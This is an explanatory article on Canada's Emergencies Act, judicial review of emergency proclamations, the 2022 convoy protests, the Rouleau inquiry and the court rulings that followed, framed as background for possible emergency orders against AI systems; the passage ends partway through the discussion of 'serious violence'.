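# Canadian court review of emergency powers, and what it could mean for government orders against AI systems

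## The Emergencies Act, reasonableness review and the Charter

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the federal government declare a national emergency and then, for a limited time, make orders that would normally need a new law from Parliament. A government has used it once, in February 2022, against protesters who had blockaded downtown Ottawa and several border crossings over COVID-19 rules. In January 2024 the Federal Court held that this use was unreasonable and exceeded the powers in the Act, and that some of the measures breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights in Canada's constitution. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed on both counts. Bronskill (2026) reported for the Canadian Press in October that the Supreme Court of Canada will hear the government's appeal, so the appeal court's reading of the Act is not final.

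No Canadian court has ruled on an emergency order to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system, give the government access to it or limit what it does. A judge ruling on one would start from the law that governed the 2022 cases: the Emergencies Act, the rules on when a court may overturn a government decision, and the Charter.

### From the War Measures Act to the Emergencies Act

Parliament passed the War Measures Act in 1914. Governments used it in both world wars and again in October 1970, after cells of the Front de libération du Québec, a violent separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec cabinet minister. Section 2 made a proclamation "conclusive evidence" of "war, invasion or insurrection, real or apprehended", so the government's statement that there was an emergency was legal proof that one existed. The Act also did not define war, invasion or insurrection.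 The Federal Court of Appeal observed that judges therefore had no power to review the government's decision.

Criticism of the 1970 episode led to the Emergencies Act eighteen years later. The Act lets the Governor in Council (GIC) declare an emergency. The GIC is the Governor General acting on the advice of ministers, which in practice means the cabinet. The original bill let the GIC declare a public order emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. After committee hearings, the government changed the bill to require a belief "on reasonable grounds", and made similar changes in about twenty subsections. Perrin Beatty, the minister who sponsored the bill, told the committee that anyone who wanted to contest a declaration could now "take us to court". Bud Bradley, the parliamentary secretary for defence, told the House of Commons that all important decisions to invoke and use the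 powers would be "challengeable in the courts".

Ministers' speeches are not statute, and Beatty had in mind a declaration "frivolously done", which sounds like an easier test to pass than the one the government failed in 2024 and 2026. But Parliament changed the bill in the same direction as the speeches, replacing a reference to an opinion with a standard that an outsider can check.

The new statute also rules some things out. During the Second World War, the government used the War Measures Act to intern Japanese Canadians. Under section 4 of the Emergencies Act, the GIC has no power to detain citizens or permanent residents on the basis of race, national or ethnic origin, religion or several other grounds. It also cannot use an emergency order to amend the Act.

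### Four kinds of emergency and one common test

The Act recognises only four kinds of emergency. Each has its own trigger, time limit and rule on consulting the provinces.

| Kind | Trigger | First declaration lasts | Provinces to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare emergency | Fire, flood, earthquake or another natural event; disease in people, animals or plants; accident or pollution | 90 days | Each province that feels the direct effects |
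| Public order emergency | "Threats to the security of Canada" | 30 days | Each province that feels the effects |
| International emergency | Intimidation, coercion, or serious force or violence, involving Canada and at least one other country | 60 days | Every province, so far as the GIC thinks appropriate and practicable |
| War emergency | War or other armed conflict, real or imminent, involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Every province, so far as the GIC thinks appropriate and practicable |

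The government's powers also differ by type of emergency and are widest in a war emergency. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies Act* (2022) notes that the government may then make any order necessary to deal with the emergency, except to impose conscription.

A public order emergency, the kind the government declared in 2022, must arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a term the Act takes from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act (CSIS Act), which governs the domestic intelligence agency. The term covers four kinds of activity: espionage or sabotage; foreign-influenced activity that harms Canada's interests and is clandestine, deceptive or threatening to a person; the threat or use of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective; and covert unlawful acts to undermine the system of government, or efforts to overthrow it by violence.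 Activities that support espionage, sabotage or serious violence also count. Lawful advocacy, protest and dissent do not, unless they are carried on with one of those activities.

Whatever its kind, the emergency must also be "so serious as to be a national emergency", a term section 3 defines for the whole Act. The situation must be urgent, critical and temporary, and it must meet one of two tests of gravity. Under paragraph (a), it "seriously endangers the lives, health or safety of Canadians" and exceeds "the capacity or authority of a province". Under paragraph (b), it seriously threatens the federal government's ability to preserve the country's "sovereignty, security and territorial integrity". Under either paragraph, it must also be a situation that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

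The condition about the provinces appears only in paragraph (a). It exists because a proclamation lets the federal government make rules in areas that the constitution normally reserves to the provinces. In the 2022 litigation, the government's lawyers distinguished a province's authority (its power to legislate) from its capacity (its practical ability to cope). The Federal Court of Appeal added that willingness is a separate matter, so a province still has capacity if it could deal with a crisis but prefers to handle it differently or not at all.

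Parliament added the closing words, about other laws of Canada, at the committee stage, and they make the Act a last resort. The appeal court did not read them as a "straitjacket", so ministers do not have to check every statute during a crisis. But they must have grounds to think that existing law, taken as a whole, is inadequate, and the convenience of emergency powers is not enough. Even a very grave event can fail this test. COVID-19 was plainly a disease in human beings, but no federal government proclaimed a public welfare emergency over it; the provinces had their own public health and emergency statutes.

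### Reasonable grounds

A minister can hold an opinion without supporting information, but a belief on reasonable grounds requires it. In *Mugesera v. Canada* (2005), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that this standard requires more than mere suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities used in civil lawsuits, and that the belief must have an objective basis in compelling and credible information. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the same standard to the Emergencies Act.

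The GIC can therefore lawfully proclaim an emergency based on credible information that pointed to a national emergency, even if that information later turns out to be false. But a proclamation fails if the GIC's belief was sincere but had little evidence to support it, or if the evidence was good but showed something that the Act does not cover.

Once a proclamation is in force, the Governor in Council may make only the orders and regulations that it believes, again on reasonable grounds, are necessary for dealing with the emergency (or "necessary or advisable" in a war emergency). An order can therefore be invalid even if the proclamation is valid.

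### Provinces, Parliament and the inquiry

The GIC normally consults the provinces before issuing a proclamation, but they generally cannot veto it. However, if the effects of a public order emergency are confined to one province, the GIC may not act unless that province has indicated that the emergency exceeds its capacity or authority. A similar rule applies to public welfare emergencies that affect only or mainly one province. If a public order emergency affects several provinces and waiting would jeopardise the response, the GIC may consult a province after the proclamation, but must do so before Parliament receives the motion to confirm it.

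The government must table that motion in both Houses within seven sitting days, along with a report on the consultations and an explanation of its reasons. The courts later treated this document, the Section 58 Explanation, as the reasons for the decision. If Parliament is adjourned or prorogued, the government must recall it within seven days. Each House takes up the motion on the next sitting day, debates it without interruption and votes. If either House defeats the motion, the emergency ends that day and every order made under it lapses. Ten senators or twenty members of the Commons can also later force a vote on revoking the declaration, after at most ten hours of debate.

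Removing a single order while leaving the emergency in place is harder for Parliament, because both Houses must normally vote to do so. If the government keeps an order out of the official gazette, the order goes to a joint committee of senators and members of the Commons. Committee members work under an oath of secrecy, and the committee can revoke the order on its own within thirty days.

The GIC may extend an emergency more than once, each time for no longer than the original period. Before each extension, it must review every order still in force and revoke those that are no longer necessary. Both Houses then vote on the extension. Within 60 days after the emergency ends, the GIC must set up an inquiry into the circumstances of the emergency and the measures taken, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days after the emergency ends. A minister must also pay reasonable compensation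 to people who suffer loss because of emergency measures, if they sign away their right to sue the Crown over those measures.

A government with a majority in the Commons is unlikely to lose the vote there, and an inquiry reports only after the emergency is over. The inquiry does not decide whether the proclamation was lawful, and its findings do not bind a judge.

### How a court reviews the decision

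A court reviews a proclamation under the Act only if somebody applies for judicial review, usually in the Federal Court, which hears challenges to federal decisions under the Federal Courts Act. In the 2022 litigation, the Attorney General of Canada, representing the government, argued that the cabinet falls outside that statute because it exists only by constitutional convention. The Federal Court of Appeal found the argument "entirely devoid of merit". The Federal Court can review what the cabinet does when it exercises a power that Parliament has given to the Governor in Council.

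The "standard of review" determines how far a judge may go in reviewing the government's decision to declare an emergency, which she does not make afresh. The leading authority on this standard is *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a citizenship case. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian agents living under false Canadian identities. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because she read an exception for the children of foreign diplomats and employees of foreign governments as covering him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that her reading was unreasonable because the exception applied only where the parents had diplomatic privileges and immunities. The Court also restated the law on how judges review government decisions generally.

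Reasonableness is now the default standard of review. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, describes a reasonable decision as one that rests on a logical chain of reasoning and makes sense in light of the law and the facts. The same question can have several reasonable answers, and a court has to accept any of them.

Suppose a by-law lets a town official set closing hours for café patios to limit noise. A café asks to close its patio at midnight. The official reads the neighbours' complaints, notes that the bedrooms next door face the patio, and sets closing time at ten. A judge who would have chosen eleven must let the decision stand. If the official had refused the request because he disliked the owner's politics, the judge could set the refusal aside, because the by-law lets him set hours only to limit noise.

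The judge starts with the decision-maker's reasons, reading them respectfully and in context, and looks for gaps or contradictions in the logic. She then tests the result against the facts and the law that bound the decision-maker, usually most importantly the statute that grants the power. Government lawyers cannot fix inadequate reasons by supplying better ones at the hearing. Failure to address a central objection counts against the decision, and when the consequences for people are severe, the reasons must reflect that severity.

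The government's latitude under reasonableness review depends heavily on the wording of the statute. A power to act "in the public interest" leaves much more room than one that depends on defined legal terms. The Attorney General argued that the GIC deserved wide latitude in both reading and applying the Act, because it sits at the top of the executive and is under pressure to prevent harm before it happens. The Federal Court of Appeal said judges should defer heavily on whether to proclaim an emergency once the legal conditions exist, because that is a policy choice. But it considered whether those conditions exist to be closer to the kind of question courts routinely answer. It conceded that the government's argument "could well have carried the day" if Parliament had left "public order emergency" undefined in the 1988 Act. An AI order under a looser statute might therefore meet a more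 deferential court.

It is reasonable to worry that this sort of review gives judges too much power. Two of the nine judges in *Vavilov*, Rosalie Abella and Andromache Karakatsanis, thought that the majority's approach left judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. The burden of proof offers some protection. Daly's *One Year of Vavilov* quotes the majority's rule that the burden falls "on the party challenging the decision to show that it is unreasonable". The appeal court's language in the convoy case is in tension with that rule. The court wrote that "it is for the decision-maker to establish the reasonableness of its decision", and faulted the cabinet for not providing evidence on a point that the Act required. Perhaps the two can be reconciled if a challenger meets the burden by showing that the reasons do not address a statutory condition, after which it is too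 late for the government to supply what is missing. But the passage goes further than that, and the Supreme Court may want to clarify it.

### Correctness review, and challenges to regulations

Under the other standard, correctness, the court determines the one right answer to the question. Correctness applies to constitutional questions, to general questions of law that matter to the legal system as a whole, and to disputes over which of two administrative bodies has jurisdiction. It can also apply where a legislature has prescribed it, or where a legislature has granted a right of appeal to a court and the appeal raises a question of law.

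The Attorney General of Saskatchewan, who intervened in the 2022 litigation, wanted the court to review the proclamation itself on a correctness standard. He argued that if the conditions in the Act were not met, the GIC had also exceeded Parliament's constitutional power over emergencies. The Federal Court of Appeal declined to apply that standard because none of the parties had challenged the Act on that ground. But it held that an interpretation of the Act that would take it beyond Parliament's emergency power could not be reasonable.

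Unlike a proclamation, an emergency order or regulation is subordinate legislation, meaning binding rules made under power delegated by a legislature. Until recently such rules had extra protection. Under the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Katz Group*, a challenger in effect had to show that a regulation was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to the purpose of the statute. Appeal courts disagreed about whether that threshold had survived *Vavilov*. York University's *Auer v Auer* (2024) contrasts the Alberta Court of Appeal, which kept it, with the Federal Court of Appeal, which did not.

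The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously settled the point in *Auer v. Auer* (2024), a challenge to federal child support guidelines made by the Governor in Council (GIC). The court applied the reasonableness standard and dropped the old threshold, but upheld the guidelines. It said the other principles in *Katz Group* remain good law, in a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Standard of Review of Regulations*. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Challenges to Subordinate Legislation* explains that a regulation must fit both the specific provisions and the overall purpose of its parent statute, but courts presume it is valid and the challenger must prove otherwise.

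*Auer* did not involve an emergency, but its rule covers regulations made by the GIC, and nothing in its reasoning exempts those made in a hurry. Someone challenging an emergency regulation today could argue that the GIC had no reasonable basis for thinking the Act allowed it, without having to prove that the regulation was unrelated to the emergency.

### What changes when the claim rests on the Charter

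In a reasonableness challenge, a court decides whether the government stayed within its statute, while in a Charter challenge it decides whether the government limited a protected right without sufficient justification. A regulation can breach the Charter even if the proclamation behind it was reasonable, and a proclamation can exceed the Act without infringing anyone's Charter rights. Calling the 2022 emergency "unconstitutional" conflates the two findings, because the courts held that the proclamation was unreasonable and outside the statute, and that certain measures made under it breached the Charter.

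The Charter rights that matter most here are in sections 2(b) and 8. Section 2(b) protects everyone's freedom of thought and expression, and that protection extends to the press and other media. Section 8 gives everyone "the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure". Because of the word "unreasonable", a court already weighs privacy against the state's needs when deciding whether section 8 was breached.

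The person who brings the claim must first show that the state has limited a right. The burden then moves to the government to justify the limit under section 1 of the Charter, which permits only "reasonable limits prescribed by law" that can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court set out the method in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Suppose, for example, that a government bans public gatherings in a flooded town so that rescue crews can use the roads.

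1. The limit must be prescribed by law, which includes a regulation. An informal instruction to the police might not qualify.
2. The objective must be pressing and substantial. Rescuing people from a flood is.
3. The measure must have a rational connection to the objective. Crowds do block roads, so the ban has one.
4. The measure must impair the right minimally, which means no more than is reasonably necessary. The government does not have to find the gentlest measure imaginable, and courts allow it a range of reasonable options. A ban that also covered a vigil in a dry park ten kilometres away would probably fail here.
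5. The good that the measure does must outweigh the harm to the right.

Judges defer less on Charter questions than in reasonableness review. The Federal Court of Appeal, following a 2024 Supreme Court ruling about casino managers in Quebec, applied the correctness standard to questions of law and to whether the facts meet the legal test. Judges defer only to findings of pure fact that they can separate from the constitutional question.

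The Act leaves the Charter in place during an emergency. Under the Act's preamble, the GIC must comply with both the Charter and an older federal statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights, when it takes emergency measures. It must also take account of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The Charter would bind the GIC even without the preamble because it is part of the constitution. Parliament can shield a statute from sections 2 and 8 of the Charter by an express declaration under section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", but it did not do so in the Emergencies Act, and the GIC cannot make such a declaration by order.

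The remedies also differ. A court that finds a decision unreasonable normally sets it aside and sends it back to the decision-maker, who may lawfully reach the same result again. Section 52 of the Constitution Act, 1982 makes a law that conflicts with the Charter "of no force or effect" to the extent of the conflict, so a judge can strike out one clause of a regulation and leave the rest. Section 24(1) of the Charter lets a person whose rights the state has infringed ask for whatever remedy the court considers "appropriate and just in the circumstances", which may include damages.

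Once an emergency is over, a court can often only declare that the government acted unlawfully. The first judgment on the February 2022 measures came in January 2024. To stop a measure while it still has effect, a challenger needs a stay, a court order that suspends the measure until the judge decides the case.

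## The 2022 convoy protests, the emergency measures and the public inquiry

The 2022 protests began over a border rule for truck drivers. In November 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada announced that from 15 January 2022 the drivers, who had been exempt, would have to be fully vaccinated against COVID-19 to enter the country. On 22 January a convoy left Prince Rupert, British Columbia, and picked up supporters on its way east. It reached Ottawa on 28 January with thousands of people and hundreds of vehicles, many of them heavy trucks. Organisers soon said they would stay until governments withdrew every COVID-19 mandate.

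### The occupation of Ottawa

The trucks brought the streets around Parliament to a standstill. The Federal Court of Appeal noted that many participants were peaceful, but there were also reports of assaults, harassment and intimidation. Horns and fireworks went off near homes, exhaust fumes entered nearby buildings, and supporters deliberately flooded the city's emergency lines with calls. The Federal Court judge who first heard the case described conditions for many residents and workers as "intolerable".

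The Ottawa police did not have enough officers to end the protest. On 2 February their chief said "there may not be a policing solution". The mayor declared a local state of emergency on 6 February, and the next day an Ontario judge granted a ten-day injunction against the horns and the parking offences, but the trucks stayed. Between 8 and 10 February the convoy had about 418 vehicles. Almost a quarter of them had children present, which made it harder for police to move in. On 14 February about 500 trucks and other vehicles were still downtown.

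The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument*, filed in 2026 to persuade the Supreme Court to hear the appeal, adds that tow-truck drivers had refused to work with governments and that former police and military personnel were advising the organisers. The memorandum argues the government's side, but the parties largely agreed on the facts and disagreed about their legal significance.

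Some participants had aims beyond the vaccine rules. A group called Canada Unity proposed forming a joint committee with the Senate and the Governor General to take over functions of government. In return, the convoy would leave. The founder of Diagolon, which the appeal court described as an extremist organisation, also came to Ottawa. Police had found firearms, ammunition and body armour at his home that January.

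### The border blockades and the Coutts arrests

Protesters also blocked six crossings into the United States. Three had reopened by the day of the proclamation, 14 February.

| Crossing | Blockade began | Traffic resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Coutts, Alberta | 29 January | 15 February |
| Ambassador Bridge, Windsor, Ontario | 6 February | 13 February |
| Blue Water Bridge, Sarnia, Ontario | 8 February | 14 February |
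| Emerson, Manitoba | 10 February | 16 February |
| Peace Bridge, Fort Erie, Ontario | 12 February | 14 February |
| Pacific Highway, Surrey, British Columbia | 12 February | 15 February |

The Ambassador Bridge mattered most to the economy. It carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States, worth over $390 million a day according to the Attorney General, and its closure cut production at car plants. Police reopened it with ordinary powers and a court injunction, but access remained limited and Windsor declared its own state of emergency the following day.

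On 5 February, an Alberta minister asked the federal government for equipment and personnel to move about 70 large trucks and 75 other vehicles at Coutts. He wrote that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices much of the west, had exhausted its local and regional options.

On the morning of 14 February the RCMP searched premises there under warrant and found 14 firearms, body armour, high-capacity magazines and a large amount of ammunition. Some of the armour bore Diagolon's insignia. Officers arrested eleven people, four of whom were charged with conspiring to murder RCMP officers. In 2024 a jury acquitted two of the four on that charge but convicted them of other offences, including a weapons offence. The other two had already pleaded guilty to lesser crimes.

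The acquittals do not show that ministers were wrong to take the plot seriously, because whether a belief is reasonable depends on the information available at the time. The arrests can support arguments both for and against using emergency powers. They were evidence that someone at a blockade might be preparing to kill, but police dealt with that danger under ordinary criminal law, before the government had any emergency powers.

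### The decision to proclaim an emergency

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau met the Incident Response Group, a body of ministers and senior officials that advises him in national crises, on 10, 12 and 13 February. The full cabinet also met on 13 February and left the final decision to him. The acting Clerk of the Privy Council, the head of the federal public service, then sent him a memorandum recommending that he invoke the Act.

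He did not have the police's full view. Brenda Lucki, the RCMP commissioner, wrote in an email to the public safety minister's chief of staff that police had not yet exhausted all available tools. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view, or the policing plan, to the Incident Response Group on 13 February.

The Governor General issued the proclamation the next day. It gave five grounds for the emergency:

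1. Continuing blockades, and threats to resist their removal by force, "in conjunction with" activities that supported serious violence against people or property for a political or ideological objective.
2. Harm to an economy still recovering from the pandemic, and threats to economic security from the blocking of trade routes and border crossings.
3. Harm to Canada's relations with its trading partners, including the United States.
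4. A breakdown in the supply of essential goods, services and resources, which might get worse if the blockades grew.
5. The potential for more unrest and violence.

The first ground closely follows the definition of a threat to the security of Canada in the CSIS Act. The second, third and fourth concern trade and supply, which that definition does not include. They might help show how serious the situation was, but a public order emergency also requires a security threat that meets the definition, so the government's legal case depended heavily on its evidence of serious violence.

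### The Emergency Measures Regulations

On 15 February the Governor in Council made two instruments under the proclamation. The first, the Emergency Measures Regulations, banned people from joining a public gathering if it could reasonably be expected to cause a "breach of the peace" by seriously disrupting trade or the movement of people and goods, interfering with critical infrastructure, or supporting the threat or use of serious violence.

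Other prohibitions applied to people who were not at a blockade. With limited exceptions, nobody could travel to an area where a banned assembly was taking place. People also could not collect or provide property, including money, to help such an assembly or benefit anyone taking part in it, so a donor in another province could commit an offence.

The Regulations also designated protected places, such as Parliament Hill and government buildings, which the authorities could secure. Because tow trucks were in short supply, the Regulations let the public safety minister, the RCMP commissioner or someone acting for them require operators to remove vehicles for reasonable compensation. An operator who refused committed an offence. The maximum penalty for breaking the Regulations was five years in prison.

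### How banks came to freeze accounts

The second instrument was the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (the Economic Order). It required banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and other financial businesses to stop dealing with any "designated person". It defined a designated person as anyone "engaged, directly or indirectly", in an activity covered by the main prohibitions in the Regulations. The order named no one, so the businesses had to determine for themselves who met the definition.

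Banks had to check "on a continuing basis" whether they held property belonging to a designated person, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures*. If they did, they had to freeze it and report it, with any information about transactions involving it, to the RCMP or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) without delay. No judge had to approve the freeze or the disclosure. Insurers had to suspend certain coverage. Crowdfunding platforms and payment processors that held such property also had to register with the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada, the federal agency that looks for money laundering and terrorist financing.

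Banks could not easily tell from a customer's transactions whether he was blocking a street, so the police supplied that information. Between 15 and 23 February, the RCMP used its own investigations and those of the Ottawa and Ontario police to give financial institutions details of about 57 people and entities. The institutions then temporarily froze about 257 accounts. There were more accounts than names because one person may hold several. A joint account may also belong to a spouse who was not at the protest.

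The order's definition of a designated person was in the present tense, so a protester who went home no longer met it. But the order set out no procedure for that protester to prove this to the bank and regain access to the account. Before the emergency ended, the RCMP began telling institutions that it no longer believed the people it had identified were engaged in the prohibited activities.

### Nine days in force

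The government put its motion to confirm the proclamation before the House of Commons on 16 February, with the Section 58 Explanation and the report on its consultations with the provinces. The House passed the motion on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The Senate received it the next day but never voted, because the government revoked the proclamation on 23 February, nine days after issuing it. Both instruments lapsed with the proclamation. According to the Department of Justice's analysis, banks could then reactivate accounts, and insurers could restore coverage, under their ordinary agreements with customers.

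By then the streets were clear. Between 17 and 21 February, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people, 110 of whom faced charges, and removed 115 vehicles. The Attorney General of Canada argues that the measures "had their intended effect". The timing is consistent with that, but it is unclear how much of the effect came from the emergency powers. Police had been asking for 1,800 more officers since 7 February, and a large operation using ordinary powers might also have worked, though perhaps more slowly or with more violence.

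### What the Rouleau commission found

On 25 April 2022, the government established the Public Order Emergency Commission, under Paul Rouleau, a judge of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, to hold the inquiry that the Act requires. The commission heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau and eight other ministers. According to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*, it also interviewed 139 people and reviewed more than 85,000 documents. Its report of more than 2,000 pages reached Parliament on 17 February 2023.

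Rouleau concluded that the government had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. He thought the cabinet had credible and compelling information that supported a reasonable belief in a threat of serious violence for a political or ideological purpose. He also thought ministers could reasonably fear that a volatile situation would become unmanageable. He did not require proof that serious violence was already happening.

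Rouleau was hesitant about this conclusion. In the statement that CPAC's *The Commission's Report* covers, he said that he did not find the factual basis "overwhelming" and that reasonable, informed people could disagree. He thought that governments and police could probably have avoided the emergency if they had prepared and cooperated better. He judged most of the measures appropriate and effective, but criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen once they stopped taking part in the protests.

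The evidence from CSIS was the hardest for Rouleau to accommodate. Its director, David Vigneault, told the commission that the service had never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada under section 2 of the CSIS Act, whose definition of that term the Emergencies Act borrows. But he also testified that he had advised Trudeau to invoke the Emergencies Act, because he understood the term to have a broader meaning in that Act.

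Rouleau did not treat the CSIS assessment as decisive. CSIS applies the definition to decide what it may investigate, whereas the GIC applies it to decide whether there is an emergency. The GIC can also draw on information from other sources. The Ontario Provincial Police's intelligence bureau, for example, had called the convoy a "threat to national security" on 7 February. Parliament gave the decision to the GIC, so Rouleau was surely right that CSIS has no veto. But the GIC still needs evidence of a threat that fits the definition, even if it applies the definition for a different purpose. Rouleau recommended that Parliament remove the borrowed definition from the Emergencies Act, which suggests that he found it a poor fit. The two courts that later considered the same evidence held that it did not meet the statutory test.

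### Why an inquiry and a court can disagree

The government asked Rouleau to examine the basis for its decision, the circumstances that led to it, and whether the measures were appropriate and effective. It did not expressly ask him whether the proclamation was lawful. *Rouleau's Overreach*, an article in the Manitoba Law Journal, questions whether his mandate allowed him to decide whether the threshold had been met. But it is hard to examine the basis for a decision under a statute without considering whether that basis was good enough.

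The Federal Court said the commission was to examine the political situation behind the protests and make recommendations for the future, while its own narrower task was to determine whether the use of the Act was consistent with the law. A commissioner can therefore spend months on police coordination, which a judge may hardly need to mention. The judge has to interpret the statute, and that interpretation will also apply in the next emergency.

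Rouleau's remark that reasonable people could disagree would, if anything, help the government in a reasonableness review, since a judge must accept any reasonable answer. But the government has that latitude only within the limits of the statute, and the courts found that it had gone outside them.

The rules of evidence also differ. Rouleau could hear witnesses explain, months later, what they had known and thought. A court reviewing a decision normally considers only the material that the decision-maker had. There are exceptions for background information, for showing that the decision-maker had no evidence at all on some point, and for procedural defects that the record does not reveal. The Federal Court used the first two exceptions to admit documents and testimony from the inquiry, including the Clerk's memorandum, Lucki's email and the CSIS evidence. The government's objection failed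 there and again on appeal. It has now asked the Supreme Court to hold that the lower courts wrongly treated the cabinet and the GIC as the same body, and so admitted documents that the GIC never had.

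## Whether there was an emergency: the two court rulings and the Supreme Court appeal

Four sets of applicants challenged the proclamation in the Federal Court between 17 and 23 February 2022, the first of them while police were still clearing Ottawa's streets. Justice Richard Mosley released his ruling on 23 January 2024 (the higher courts date it 29 January). Three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously dismissed the government's appeal in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

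Both courts held that the government had no reasonable grounds to believe there was either a threat to the security of Canada or a national emergency. The Act requires reasonable grounds for both, so the government must win on both points for the Supreme Court to uphold the proclamation.

### Who could sue, and why the case outlived the emergency

A person who asks the Federal Court to review a decision must normally be "directly affected" by it, meaning that the decision affects their rights, imposes an obligation on them or causes them harm. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, who had joined the Ottawa protest, met that test because banks had frozen their accounts, but the two men who applied with them did not meet it.

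Kristen Nagle, a nurse who had stayed in a hotel near the protest, also failed, as did Canadian Frontline Nurses, where she was a director. No bank had frozen their accounts, and Mosley found it "inconceivable" that anyone would charge them more than a year later. He also found that Nagle had misbehaved in the litigation, for example by broadcasting a hearing against the court's instructions. The appeal court upheld both findings and noted that she could still challenge the emergency rules if the authorities ever prosecuted her.

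The Canadian Constitution Foundation and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, two organisations that litigate over civil liberties, made most of the legal argument. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's (2024) written submissions on the appeal set out the challengers' case in detail. Mosley gave both organisations public interest standing, which lets an organisation bring an important legal question to court even if the decision does not affect it directly. Giving them standing may well have changed the result, since Mosley wrote that he had been leaning towards the government's side at the outset and acknowledged that their arguments had influenced his thinking.

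The Attorney General also asked the Federal Court to dismiss the cases as moot because the proclamation and the measures had lapsed, so no order could have any practical effect. The challengers conceded that there was no live dispute, but relied on *Borowski v. Canada* (1989), in which the Supreme Court set out when judges may decide a moot case anyway. Mosley agreed to decide the cases because the two sides were still real adversaries with a full record, and he saw a "social cost" in leaving the law uncertain when a government might take similar measures again. He added that Parliament's choice of the words "reasonable grounds" suggested it expected judicial review.

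If the judge had ruled the other way, the promise of judicial review would have meant very little, because the emergency lasted nine days and the first judgment took almost two years.

### Which documents the judges could use

The Act gives the power to proclaim an emergency to the Governor in Council (GIC), and the government tried to use that wording to limit the evidence. When the Canadian Constitution Foundation asked for the records behind the decision, the Attorney General listed six documents: the proclamation, the Regulations, the Economic Order and the three orders in council that made them. He withheld the submissions to the GIC as cabinet confidences, which the Canada Evidence Act protects. After the foundation asked the court to order more disclosure, he handed over redacted minutes of the cabinet meeting and of the three Incident Response Group meetings. The two organisations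 then won permission to add documents and testimony from the Rouleau inquiry.

The Attorney General of Canada argues that the GIC and the cabinet are different bodies. The cabinet is a private forum for political discussion, while the GIC makes legal instruments, which officials must register and publish. He says that the GIC had its own record, made up of the minister's recommendation, the draft instruments and related papers. He adds that it acted on 14 and 15 February, after the cabinet had met on the 13th. On this view, a court reviewing the proclamation may look at the GIC's record but not at what ministers heard at the cabinet meeting.

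The Federal Court of Appeal called the idea of a separate GIC meeting a "fiction". By constitutional convention, the Governor General has to accept the cabinet's advice, and the federal government's own manuals treat the two bodies as equivalent. If the Attorney General were right, the judges would have seen only the legal instruments, the Section 58 Explanation and certificates claiming secrecy for everything else. The appeal court read its earlier rulings in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation* (2017) and *China Mobile* (2023) as equating the GIC with the cabinet, while the Attorney General cites the same rulings as examples of courts reviewing the GIC's decision.

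The court's argument is stronger. The Act requires somebody to hold a belief on reasonable grounds, and it is hard to see how a body that formally approves what ministers send it could form that belief independently of them. But a narrower objection deserves more attention than it has had. Even if the cabinet was the real decision-maker, it did not have every document the government held.

For example, the appeal court cited the email from RCMP Commissioner Brenda Lucki as advice she gave "Cabinet". But she had sent it to a minister's chief of staff, and she testified that she had been unable to present her view to the Incident Response Group.

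In *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026), Paul Daly, an administrative law scholar who says he assisted counsel for the Canadian Constitution Foundation in the case, welcomed the court's "constitutional realism." He also points out that the government keeps wide powers to claim secrecy for cabinet papers, so a future challenger may see less of them than these challengers did.

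### Where the judges deferred and where they did not

The appeal court deferred heavily on the choice to proclaim an emergency and much less on the legal conditions for it. It based this distinction on section 17 of the Emergencies Act, under which the Governor in Council (in practice, the cabinet) "may" proclaim an emergency when it "believes, on reasonable grounds" that one exists. If there were a public order emergency and the cabinet preferred to rely on ordinary policing, a judge would have little room to review that choice.

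That choice arises only if the conditions exist. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argued that the government's powers come "from the Emergencies Act, not emergencies themselves", so the same conditions apply even when a situation becomes urgent.

The Attorney General sought deference on the conditions too, citing Rouleau's remark that "threat" and "serious" are open-ended concepts. The judges replied that vague wording does not make an objective test discretionary, and that Parliament had made "threat" more precise by using a definition from the CSIS Act.

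### What counts as serious violence

Only one part of that definition was at issue, the part about serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective. Nobody disputed that the protesters had such an objective, so the argument was about violence.

The Attorney General first argued that the borrowed definition could have a different meaning in the Emergencies Act, because CSIS and the GIC use it for different purposes. The court rejected this argument. Nine other federal statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Privacy Act, borrow the same definition, and if its meaning changed with the context, there could be as many as eleven versions. The Attorney General had also never explained what the different meaning was.

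The judges thought the test should, if anything, be stricter for emergencies. CSIS needs a warrant before it takes measures that would limit a Charter right, but a proclamation lets ministers restrict assemblies and create criminal offences without a judge's approval.

The government proposed a low threshold for violence against people, which would include anything worse than minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. The court required at least "bodily harm", which the Criminal Code defines as a hurt or injury that interferes with someone's health or comfort and is "more than merely transient or trifling in nature". The Attorney General of Canada objects that this imports a criminal law standard. It does, but the standard is not very demanding, since a broken finger would presumably meet it and the court did not require any danger to life. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association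 thought the standard was, if anything, too low.

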